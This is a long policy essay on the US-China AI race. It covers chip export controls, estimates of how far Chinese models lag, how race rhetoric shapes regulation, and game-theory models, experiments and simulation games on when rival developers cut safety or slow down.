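The American government is still closing gaps in its export controls. Chinese companies could legally rent advanced chips in foreign data centres until 19 November 2026, when a new rule took effect. Data centres now need a licence to provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to five countries, including Malaysia, where officials fear they will be diverted. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8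 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

### Chinese chips and Chinese efficiency

Export controls may also push China to make the chips it can no longer buy. China's self-sufficiency in AI chips rose from below 10% in 2020 to 41% in 2025, according to *Where Are They Now* in the newsletter Eye on China. In January 2026 the Chinese government told agents to block imports of Nvidia's H200, a chip that Washington had agreed to let China buy. Nvidia had sold none there by late April.

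But 41% of a small market is not much computing power. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, to produce the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in 2026, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, gives a similar figure even on assumptions that favour Huawei. The main obstacle this year is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. Huawei has used up most of its foreign stockpile, and Chinese factories make too little. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese memory alone, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. The controls also keep the most advanced chip-making machines out of China, so its factories cannot fit as many transistors into the same area.

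Scarcity can also make developers use their chips more carefully. DeepSeek trained the base model for R1 with about 2.8 million hours of chip time, using chips that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with the first controls. A few months earlier, Meta had used 30.8 million hours on faster chips for a model of similar quality. An essay in Phenomenal World (2025) argues that the restrictions may well have encouraged Chinese innovation instead of holding it back. This effect is hard to separate from ordinary progress, because American companies, which were less short of chips, were also learning to train models more cheaply.

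If the scarcity of chips did produce better methods, the export controls may also have helped American developers, who were in the lead. DeepSeek published its methods, and the Americans could apply them with many times more chips.

American developers may also have gained chips, because when supply is limited, the chips China cannot buy go to someone else. Suppose that without controls China would have had 20% of the world's AI computing power instead of 10%, and that the whole difference would have come from the American share. The controls would then have raised the American share from 62% to 72%. That is a 16% increase in American computing power, which by the same formula brings a given level of AI forward by three to six weeks. This is an upper estimate for the assumed shares, because Nvidia would have ordered more chips from its suppliers if it had more Chinese customers.

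### How far behind China is

Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reports a 2.7% gap between the best American and Chinese models, a figure from Stanford University's annual AI Index. A percentage gap like this is not very informative, and a time lag is easier to interpret, because gaining a few points may take a week on one test and a year on another.

Most of the recent estimates concern open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best of these are Chinese. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached each major open model's score. On 3 December 2026 the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier, while the best closed model scored 368. The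 lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the model in November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer lag in hacking and computer security.

| What is compared | Lag behind the frontier | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average (4 to 14) | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
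| Kimi K3.1 Pro, 3 December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, on cyber skills | 6 to 7 months | Barry |

Computing power alone would predict a longer lag. The United States has about seven times as much as China, which by the formula should put it 9 to 17 months ahead. Chinese developers may be using their chips more efficiently or concentrating them on fewer projects. Because they are following, they can also read published research, see which approaches worked, and train their own models on American models' answers. A country that catches up in this way could find it much harder to take the lead. American companies may also have stronger models that they have not released, in which case all these lags are underestimates.

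None of this shows how large the gap would be without export controls. Anthropic, which wants tighter controls and competes with Chinese companies, calls them "incredibly successful". Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that Chinese developers lack computing power partly because of the controls and partly because they have less money. So Chinese companies might have stayed behind even without the controls.

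### How the race argument affects the rules

American politicians of both parties use competition with China as a reason to regulate AI lightly. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz said that America had to beat China in the AI race, and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked senators at the same hearing for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes all three and describes the fear of falling behind as a powerful political argument against AI rules.

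The Trump administration has acted on that argument. The president revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, said the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 begins by stating that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. It proposes to remove regulatory barriers, discourage state laws on AI and speed up approval of data centres.

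Companies had been making the same argument for years. Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors trace the argument's history in *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), and one of them retells much of it in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission to the Action Plan and connected it to every proposal.

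People also use the argument to ask for money. In 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch".

This record shows that companies use the argument widely and that officials repeat it, but not how often it changed a decision. Governor Newsom vetoed the California bill, but his stated reason was that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them. Many of the rules in question were also light. Biden's order mainly required developers of the largest models to report what they were training and how their safety tests had gone. Dropping such a requirement may make AI less safe, but it saves a developer very little time.

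Faster approval of data centres could matter more. If it gave American developers 10% more computing power at any given date, it would bring progress forward by two to four weeks. Rivalry with China would be only part of the cause, because the companies are also racing one another. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage saying that the actual race to AGI is mostly between companies headquartered in the United States.

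### The net effect on the leader

MacroPolo found that researchers who had studied in China as undergraduates made up 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022. If all of them became 2 to 6% less productive, as Flynn and colleagues found for ethnically Chinese scientists in general, American AI research would lose between 0.8 and 2.3% of its output. Over three years, that would cause a delay of about one to four weeks. The extra chips and faster approvals in the examples above would together save five to nine weeks. On these rough numbers, worse relations would bring human-level AI forward by between ten days and eight weeks.

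The estimated direction of the effect could easily be wrong, because two of the inputs are assumptions about what would have happened otherwise. The direction also depends on how far away human-level AI is, since more chips and faster approvals speed up progress once, while losing researchers slows it every year. If human-level AI were 20 years away, the same loss of productivity would delay it by two to five months, not counting the effect of students who never came. Tomasik's doubt about the direction was reasonable in 2013, when he was writing about a distant technology. If human-level AI is as close as many researchers now expect, weaker cooperation probably speeds it up slightly.

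The effect could be much larger if a government becomes frightened enough to take over the companies' computers and pool them, or if China devotes all its resources to overtaking. Either depends a good deal on what each government believes the other is trying to do.

### What China is trying to do

Chinese policy papers focus mainly on putting AI to use. The AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive national AI plan, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. It aims to spread AI through industry, and its most pressing concerns are growth and an ageing population. The five-year plan published in March 2026 says China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but does not commit to a particular approach. The Chinese term translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which sounds less dramatic than AGI.

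Governments can write one thing and do another, so their actions are better evidence. Beijing has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state-led attempt at AGI would require. Huawei's large data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. Its decision to block the H200 is stronger evidence. A government that expected superintelligence within a few years, and believed that the winner would dominate the world, would be very unlikely to refuse the best chips it could get. Refusing them makes sense for a government that is planning further ahead and wants its own chip industry to have customers.

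There is evidence on the other side. The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba's AI business and Zhipu have said they want to build AGI. The Bank of China has announced a trillion yuan of investment in AI, and the government has advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs not to travel to the United States. The investment and the travel advice suggest that Beijing sees AI as strategically important, though this falls well short of racing to superintelligence.

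It is harder to tell whether China chose this course or had to settle for it. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says relying entirely on computing power would make little sense for companies with fewer advanced chips and less capital. If those shortages explain China's priorities, the priorities could change once it has more of both. Export controls may be keeping China out of a race, or its leaders may be taking them as evidence that the United States is racing against China.

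Rendall and colleagues note that Washington has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has repeatedly loosened the controls. This is partly because officials disagree about what winning means. Several members of the Biden administration thought that whoever reached AGI first would gain lasting dominance, so they tried to deny China chips. Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser to Trump, has called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction. Officials who agree with him think the United States wins if the rest of the world runs on American technology, which is a reason to sell chips.

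### Whether talk of a race can start one

A friend of Tomasik's suggested that it might be better not to discuss AI arms races in public, because governments that took the idea seriously might start racing earlier, leaving less time to work on safety. Tomasik added that government interest could also encourage private developers to speed up.

Tomasik still thought the risk of discussing the subject was fairly small. Films had already made powerful AI familiar, so nobody could keep the basic idea secret. Governments could not design restrictions or ways of verifying them without understanding the technology. If they started thinking about it decades ahead, they would have time to negotiate and less reason to panic. People who want better cooperation between states could also make a stronger case if they could explain what it would prevent. He added that few experts on military arms races seem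 to worry about discussing them, though he admitted that those who do worry would keep quiet.

Much of this still holds, but the argument about time does not, because negotiators no longer have decades to reach an agreement. Tomasik was also thinking of people who mention a race in order to prevent it, whereas many people who talk about a race now want their country to win it.

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished the dangers of an actual race from the dangers of race rhetoric, which can do harm even if nobody is racing. People who believe they are in a race are less willing to deliberate carefully about safety or work with the other side. The rhetoric can also start a race, because each government hears the other announce that it intends to win. They recommended presenting AI as a shared project with benefits for everyone.

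There is some sign of this in China. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration published its Action Plan. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant said that the plan's opening line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. One remark is weak evidence, but it fits the mechanism. Rendall and colleagues likewise warn that China may feel compelled to race if the American account of a race takes hold.

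The Cold War offers a better-documented case. In the late 1950s American politicians, including John F. Kennedy, warned that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Satellite photographs soon showed otherwise, and in September 1961 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had 10 to 25 launchers, fewer than the United States. The Kennedy administration continued its build-up anyway, and the United States ended up with 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union, now well behind, built up its own force through the rest of the decade.

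The Soviet Union would probably have built more missiles anyway, and it had encouraged the mistake by boasting about its rockets. China, by contrast, has not boasted of being close to superintelligence. Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". If that is right, American officials can warn about the dangers of a race without claiming that China has already joined it.

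## When rivals cut safety and when they slow down

A company or government that fears a rival can skip safety work, or it can slow down if it fears an accident more than defeat and expects the rival to slow down too. Economists and political scientists have built formal models to work out which response to expect. A modeller assumes what the competitors want, know and can do, then looks for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor could do better by changing only its own. The conclusions follow mathematically from the assumptions, so anyone who doubts the conclusions has to question the assumptions.

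### A contest decided once

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. They assumed the following:

- Each team has a capability, c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely.
- Each team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first. The AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.
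- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

When µ is small, the teams are nearly equal in skill and the one that skimps most on safety wins, but skimping helps little when µ is large because skill usually decides who wins.

Suppose two teams have e = 1 and µ = 1.5, and at first neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. If both choose the same safety level s, each wins half the time. If one team then lowers its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by 1/µ of a point, or two-thirds of a point. Each extra win is worth s, because the rival's success was worth nothing to it, so the team gains two-thirds of s. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, disaster is now one point more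 likely, which lowers its expected payoff by half a point. The team stops cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = 0.75, which leaves a 25% chance of disaster.

If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, a team with capability x chooses a safety level of x/2. The stronger team always wins, and its capability averages 1, so its safety averages 0.5 and the risk of disaster doubles to 50%.

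If both teams' capabilities are public, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows. With a lead of 0.3, it can choose a safety level of 0.3 without being overtaken, because its rival would have to drop every precaution just to draw level. Two teams are 0.5 apart on average, and the risk is 52%.

Knowledge makes things worse here because teams can adjust their safety to their situation. A team that knows it is weak expects to lose anyway, so it has little to lose by taking risks. Teams that learn they are closely matched push each other's safety down towards zero. A team that knows nothing has to choose one safety level for every possible situation, and it has an even chance of winning with whatever it builds.

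The same formulas give the risk of disaster in other cases:

| Case | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Enmity halved to 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams instead of two | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Skill matters more (µ = 3) | 0% | 15% | 30% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk in every column, which supports Tomasik's view that relations between rivals affect how carefully they build AI. Adding teams usually raises the risk, except when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability. In that case, having more teams makes the winner less likely to be a weak one that gambled. The risk is always lowest when teams don't know any team's capability, including their own. Once they know their own, learning about their rivals' can lower or raise the risk, and it lowers it slightly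 when enmity is 0.5.

Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that the case of complete ignorance was close to reality, since nobody knew how hard AI would be or which approach would work. Companies are much less ignorant now that they can test their own models every week. The 2013 model also leaves out time. Each team decides once, so no team can wait or respond to a rival cutting corners. The model can therefore show how careful the winner will be, but not whether rivalry brings AI sooner.

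### Lucky winners and dangerous laggards

A stronger team does not always win. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, kept most of the earlier model but gave the weaker side a chance. Two states compete, and each has a performance k, its capability minus its safety. State 1 wins with probability

exp(m × k₁) / (exp(m × k₁) + exp(m × k₂))

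where m is the decisiveness of the race. If state 1 leads by 0.5, it wins 62% of the time when m is 1 and more than 99% of the time when m is 10. Armstrong and colleagues' model is the extreme case in which m is infinite.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small gain in speed raises the odds of winning by more. Decisiveness also determines whether it helps to know a rival's strength. States may learn that they are far apart, which eases the pressure on both, or that they are close, which leads both to cut safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the first effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive. In most races, then, their model makes disaster less likely when capabilities are public than when they are private, the opposite of the earlier model's result at full enmity.

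In 1942, during the Manhattan Project, the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. His colleagues calculated that this was very improbable, but some stayed worried until the first test. They pressed on partly because nobody in Washington knew how little progress Germany had made. Albert Einstein later said he "would have done nothing for the bomb" if he had known the Germans would fail.

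It is unclear how decisive a race to human-level AI would be. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be highly decisive when the new technology is a new version of an existing one, and much less decisive when researchers are still searching for an idea that works. The reliable gains from more computing power suggest a fairly decisive race. If human-level AI needs an idea that nobody has had yet, luck will matter more.

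Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) focuses on the state that is behind. In its model, two states learn more about a risky technology over time and can use it at any point or wait until they understand it better. If they are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is weak, the laggard avoids risky versions unless it catches up, so a close race is more dangerous. But if they are very hostile and the laggard is nearly as capable as the leader, the laggard will gamble on a risky version to get ahead, and everyone becomes safer if it catches up.

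American export controls may help to keep China some months behind. In this model, a capable and hostile rival gambles when it is a short distance behind, so slowing China a little could be worse than slowing it a great deal or not at all. That would matter only if Chinese leaders believed they were in a race for a decisive prize, and so far they do not appear to.

Stafford and colleagues find that safety research can also lead states to take more risks. When states have been avoiding the riskiest versions of a technology, making those versions somewhat safer can tempt states to use them. The extra use then offsets part of the safety benefit or outweighs it.

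A leader can also persuade a laggard to hold back. In Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* (2022), named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, the state behind agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The bargain needs no outside enforcer because each state gains more by keeping it than by breaking it. When the rewards of being first are high, though, the bargain works only if the gap between the two states is of certain sizes.

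### Firms that can watch each other

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them to. In their model, each firm can change speed at any moment and immediately see what the other is doing.

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (as fast as it can go). Its capability is the sum of its past progress, and the capability frontier is the higher of the two firms' capabilities. The safety threshold is the highest capability AI can have without danger, given the state of alignment research and of the institutions that have to cope with AI. The threshold rises at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1, which neither firm can change.

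Disaster can happen only while the frontier is above the threshold. It then arrives at a hazard rate λ, which may rise as the frontier gets further ahead. Pausing does not remove this danger immediately, because existing systems stay dangerous until safety catches up. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. The firms care only about those profits, so they ignore the disaster's effects on everyone else.

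In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm earns exp(αA − βB) before any disaster, where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. Its own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers its profit at rate β. They assume that α is larger than β, so both firms earn more when they advance together.

For illustration, suppose α = 0.3, β = 0.2 and g = 0.5, with time measured in years. If both firms race, their profits grow at α − β, which is 10% a year. If both pace, they keep level with the safety threshold, so they advance half as fast and their profits grow at 5% a year. Racing therefore adds 5 percentage points to annual profit growth. Suppose also that the hazard is a constant λ₀ whenever the frontier is above the threshold. The firms then gain from racing only if λ₀ is below 0.05, or roughly a 5% chance of disaster each year.

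The exact comparison uses the present value of future profits, discounted at a rate r. For two firms that start level with each other and with the threshold, and whose profits start at 1, these values are:

joint pacing = 1 / (r − g(α − β))

joint racing = 1 / (r + λ₀ − (α − β))

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when the hazard λ₀ is at least (1 − g)(α − β), which is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 in the example. The discount rate r cancels out, so this threshold does not depend on it. If r is 0.15, pacing is worth 10 at any hazard, while racing is worth 14.3 at a hazard of 0.02, 10 at 0.05 and 6.7 at 0.10.

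### Why the better outcome may not happen

This comparison only shows which of two joint outcomes the firms would prefer, but each firm can choose only its own strategy. Pacing or racing is an equilibrium only if every firm's speed is its best reply to the other's strategy, and this must be checked separately for each.

Under the strategy that Fudenberg and Koh study, a firm that falls behind races until it has caught up. So if one firm breaks away from joint pacing, the other starts racing at once, and the first gets a race without a lead. Breaking away is unattractive whenever joint pacing is worth more than joint racing, so joint pacing is an equilibrium under the same condition as before, λ₀ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β). Below that cutoff, joint pacing cannot last, because either firm can guarantee itself at least the value of joint racing by racing.

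Suppose instead that the leader considers slowing down alone, dropping briefly to the speed of the safety threshold while its rival keeps racing. The rival's progress hurts the leader either way, so β does not affect the choice. By slowing down, the leader gives up growth in its own profits of (1 − g)α, or 0.15 in the example, and avoids a hazard of λ₀. Racing therefore remains an equilibrium until λ₀ exceeds 0.15, three times the level at which both firms would have been better off pacing.

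There are three regions:

| Condition | Hazard in the example | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| λ₀ < (1 − g)(α − β) | below 0.05 | Racing only |
| (1 − g)(α − β) ≤ λ₀ ≤ (1 − g)α | 0.05 to 0.15 | Racing or pacing |
| λ₀ > (1 − g)α | above 0.15 | Pacing, but not racing |

If the hazard rises with distance from the threshold, the same cutoffs apply to the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold equally valuable. "Racing" and "pacing" in the table are two particular strategies in which each firm bases its choices only on current capabilities and the safety threshold. The paper does not rule out every other pattern of behaviour.

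In the middle region, the firms face something like the stag hunt. The width of this region is (1 − g)β, so it depends on how much each firm loses from the other's progress. If α and β were 0.5 and 0.4 instead of 0.3 and 0.2, growth when both firms race would be the same as before, but they could remain stuck in a race at hazards as high as 0.25.

The region where only racing is an equilibrium is more troubling for everyone outside the firms. Both firms earn more there when both race than when both slow down, so they are not in a prisoner's dilemma. At a hazard of 0.04, they would accept a one-in-three chance of disaster over ten years. If the disaster were human extinction, hardly anyone else would make that choice. Better communication between the firms would not change their decision. They would slow down only if their payoffs changed, for example because they were liable for harm or cared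 about people other than their shareholders.

Pacing can also fail because it starts too late. In one example, the hazard is 0.10, the discount rate is 0.15, and both firms are level with each other but already above the safety threshold. To pace, they must first pause until safety catches up, earning flat profits and still running the risk. The pause is worthwhile if it lasts less than about three years and three months. If it would take longer, the firms do better to keep racing, even though they would have paced had they started at the threshold.

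Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain because the firms give up less growth by waiting. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example lowers the cutoffs from 0.05 and 0.15 to 0.02 and 0.06. But Fudenberg and Koh show that when the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily with distance, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as AI can. Patience helps in that case too, because patient firms give more weight to the high risks late in a race.

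The paper also models firms that can base their choices on everything that has happened so far. Each firm can then threaten to race forever if the other ever stops pacing. This threat is credible where racing is an equilibrium. It then sustains permanent pacing if and only if both firms prefer pacing to racing at every point. When risk is low and the firms discount the future heavily enough, no threat works and they race forever.

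### Progress that rivals cannot see

Companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, so a rival may learn about an advance months late. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag L between developing a model and deploying it. They assume that rivals see a model only once it is deployed, which is also when it starts to earn money and create risk.

A firm that secretly switches from pacing to racing now has L years before anyone reacts, and in that time it builds a lead of (1 − g)L. Its rival can then start racing too, but can only match the firm's speed, so the lead lasts and keeps raising the cheating firm's profits until a disaster occurs. A longer lag makes cheating more tempting.

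How long a lag pacing can survive depends on the hazard. With the same numbers as before and r = 0.15, the paper's formula gives these limits:

| Constant hazard | Longest lag at which the firms can sustain pacing |
|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | None |
| 0.055 | 6 months |
| 0.06 | 1 year |
| 0.10 | 5 years and 9 months |
| 0.15 or more | Any |

The figures depend on invented parameters, so the pattern matters more than the values. Where pacing is only slightly better than racing, even a lag of several months can stop firms from pacing. The firms are then much closer to a prisoner's dilemma, since both prefer pacing but neither can trust the other to keep to it. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal internal progress, for example by letting an outside evaluator work inside the company.

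This result is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information is dangerous, because the two models involve different kinds of information. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how strong their rivals are before making a single irreversible choice, and nothing they learn can discourage cheating later. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms learn how fast their rivals are moving while there is still time to respond. Knowing that a rival is close may tempt a firm to cut safety, but the firm has a reason not to if it knows the rival would quickly notice.

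### From firms to states

The players in this model are firms. In a footnote, Fudenberg and Koh say only that they think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

Some of the logic probably carries over to governments, which also fear disasters that would hurt both sides and also hide what they are doing. The assumption that α exceeds β is harder to transfer. It means both sides gain when they advance equally, which makes sense for two companies in a growing market, but a government that cares mainly about its power relative to a rival gains nothing from equal progress.

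The model also has no point at which one firm wins outright. Profits rise smoothly with capability, so a firm that is slightly behind earns slightly less. A government that expects the first superintelligence to bring lasting dominance sees a contest more like the one in *Racing to the Precipice*, which happens once and has a single winner. Someone who shares that expectation should give less weight to the hopeful parts of Fudenberg and Koh's results.

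Both firms in the model also know the hazard, the speed of safety progress and where the threshold is, but nobody knows these things about real AI. If one government believes the yearly hazard is 0.02 and another believes it is 0.20, the first may see no reason to slow down, and the second cannot make the frontier safe by slowing down on its own. If both governments accepted the same evidence about the danger, that might therefore encourage restraint as much as better relations would.

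### What people do in a laboratory race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited 471 participants online and analysed the choices of 338, 44% of whom were South African. Participants played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology.

In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a company forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more within the round. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 unit, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

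A winner could lose everything, and the chance of this rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Over the expected nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would average 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe would average 61 units each if the maximum risk was 10%, but only 27 if it was 60% and 7 if it was 90%. So players in the two riskier groups had a strong shared interest in choosing Safe.

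From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% in both the 60% and 90% groups. The researchers added the 10% group only after seeing the first results. They had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they were not. They had also predicted that a player's taste for gambling would affect how often the player chose Unsafe, but they found no significant link.

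The clearest pattern was that players copied their opponents. The odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it. This fits Fudenberg and Koh's middle region, where each side's restraint depends on the other's, though people may copy each other out of irritation as much as strategy.

The finding in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, players who were behind seemed more likely to switch to Unsafe. But the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two most detailed analyses (p = 0.048, against 0.113 in the other), and a simpler analysis found a slight effect in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han also looked for it only after their planned tests had failed, which makes a chance result more likely. The result fits Stafford and colleagues' prediction about capable laggards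 but adds little support for it.

### What people do in simulation games

Role-playing games lack the controls of an experiment, but they let players negotiate, spy and make treaties. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 43 sessions of one such game, Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Usually, two teams played the American and Chinese governments and two played large technology companies. On each turn, the teams chose policies and decided how to allocate their AI research, openly or in secret. A facilitator decided what happened, rolling dice for uncertain outcomes such as whether an advanced AI was safe.

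Most sessions had 8 to 12 players, though a few at conferences had up to 60. Players included people from AI companies, think tanks, insurers and university courses, and at least 39 of the 43 sessions had someone who worked on AI or was training to. The results are the recollections of the three people who ran the sessions, who had filled in a record for only 17 of them. A fourth author helped them compare their conclusions.

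In almost every session, the facilitator explicitly offered a team the chance to delay deploying its most advanced AI. Immediate safety concerns never led a team to accept, even though many players knew about the risks and the company teams spent much of the game telling governments how important safety was. Companies tended to put off safety research until the end, or tried to get governments to pay for it.

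A few sessions produced agreements to slow down or to develop AI jointly, but teams often broke them, usually teams with a lot of research capacity. A company might sign a treaty against advancing the frontier and then continue in secret. Hidden progress encourages this kind of cheating in Fudenberg and Koh's model. In quite a few sessions, the losing side attacked the leader to stop it, sometimes with cyberweapons and sometimes with military force. Gruetzemacher and colleagues came away more worried about war.

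Some sessions went well. The best outcomes came when players recognised the danger early and built trust over several turns before signing agreements with strong verification. Pausing development before the most advanced systems existed also tended to help. Both took more foresight than most teams showed, since government players were often still reacting to one problem while companies were creating another.

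The game's design partly explains this. Its creators made governments fall behind unless they acted early, and they gave each team conditions for winning. Players also have less to lose by breaking a promise near the end of a game, because nobody can retaliate after the last turn. The same three people designed the game, judged the players' actions and reported the lessons, and they acknowledge that they may have steered the stories.

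Neither study can show what a government would do. The online participants were strangers who could not talk to each other, and a reckless winner endangered only itself, so the experiment left out the shared disaster that gives rivals a reason to cooperate. The role-players could talk, but nobody's country was at stake, and most of those playing China's leaders were young, well-educated Europeans and North Americans. Real governments have intelligence agencies, officials who can object and years to change their minds. They also have armies and voters, which might make them more or less cautious than the players.

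## The argument that a state must race because its rival will

People who want their country to race for advanced AI often accept that racing is dangerous. They think holding back would be worse, because a rival would get there first. Their argument has four premises:

1. The first state to build sufficiently advanced AI will gain decisive power over the others.
2. A rival will build it whatever this state does.
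3. The rival's victory would be worse than this state's own.
4. A state that is ahead can later spend part of its lead on safety.

If all four are true, a state that slows down alone gives up control without making anyone safer.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this argument in June 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that China could still get it first. He thought a "healthy lead" would give democracies a margin of error during the dangerous period when superintelligence arrived, and that American leadership was the only realistic way to stop it from spreading.

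Two similar proposals followed that year. In October Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for an "entente" of democracies that would use AI to gain military superiority and share the benefits with countries that joined them. He hoped for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the West's position at the end of the Cold War. In November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission asked Congress for its Manhattan Project-like programme, the first of 32 recommendations according to the government technology news site MeriTalk. A journalist who studied the report called the evidence for the recommendation "threadbare" in *An influential congressional commission is calling for a militarized race*.

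Amodei's company, Anthropic, has since put more weight on the danger. The technology investor Charles Ferguson writes in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026) that Anthropic was advocating a pause in AI development by June 2026. He thinks a pause would be unwise and unlikely to work.

### Whether AI would give one state decisive power

Like Tomasik's argument, the case for racing depends most on the first premise. The political scientist James Fearon disputes that premise in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania.

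Fearon starts from the fact that nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion by much stronger countries. AI would remove this protection only if it let a state destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons before launch, or stop almost all of them from reaching their targets.

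Fearon thinks a successful disarming strike and an effective missile shield are both unlikely. A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse. The defender could add decoys and choose its movements by coin toss, which no amount of intelligence can predict without the necessary information. A missile shield would face similar problems, and a rival could look for ways around it.

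Fearon thinks AI might still lead nuclear states to build more weapons and adopt riskier procedures to protect their deterrents. He worries more that it will help individuals and small groups make biological and chemical weapons. But if he is right, neither the United States nor China could conquer the other by reaching AGI first, and the loser would have much less to fear than Aschenbrenner supposed. Countries without nuclear weapons would have less protection.

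Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, makes a similar argument about conventional war. AI might find the best available strategy, but that strategy would still be a gamble. When Germany attacked France in 1940, the French and British could have encircled its army if they had understood the plan sooner. In Ukraine, both sides have answered new drones with jamming and even netting. Winning battles doesn't guarantee political control, as the United States found in Afghanistan and Iraq.

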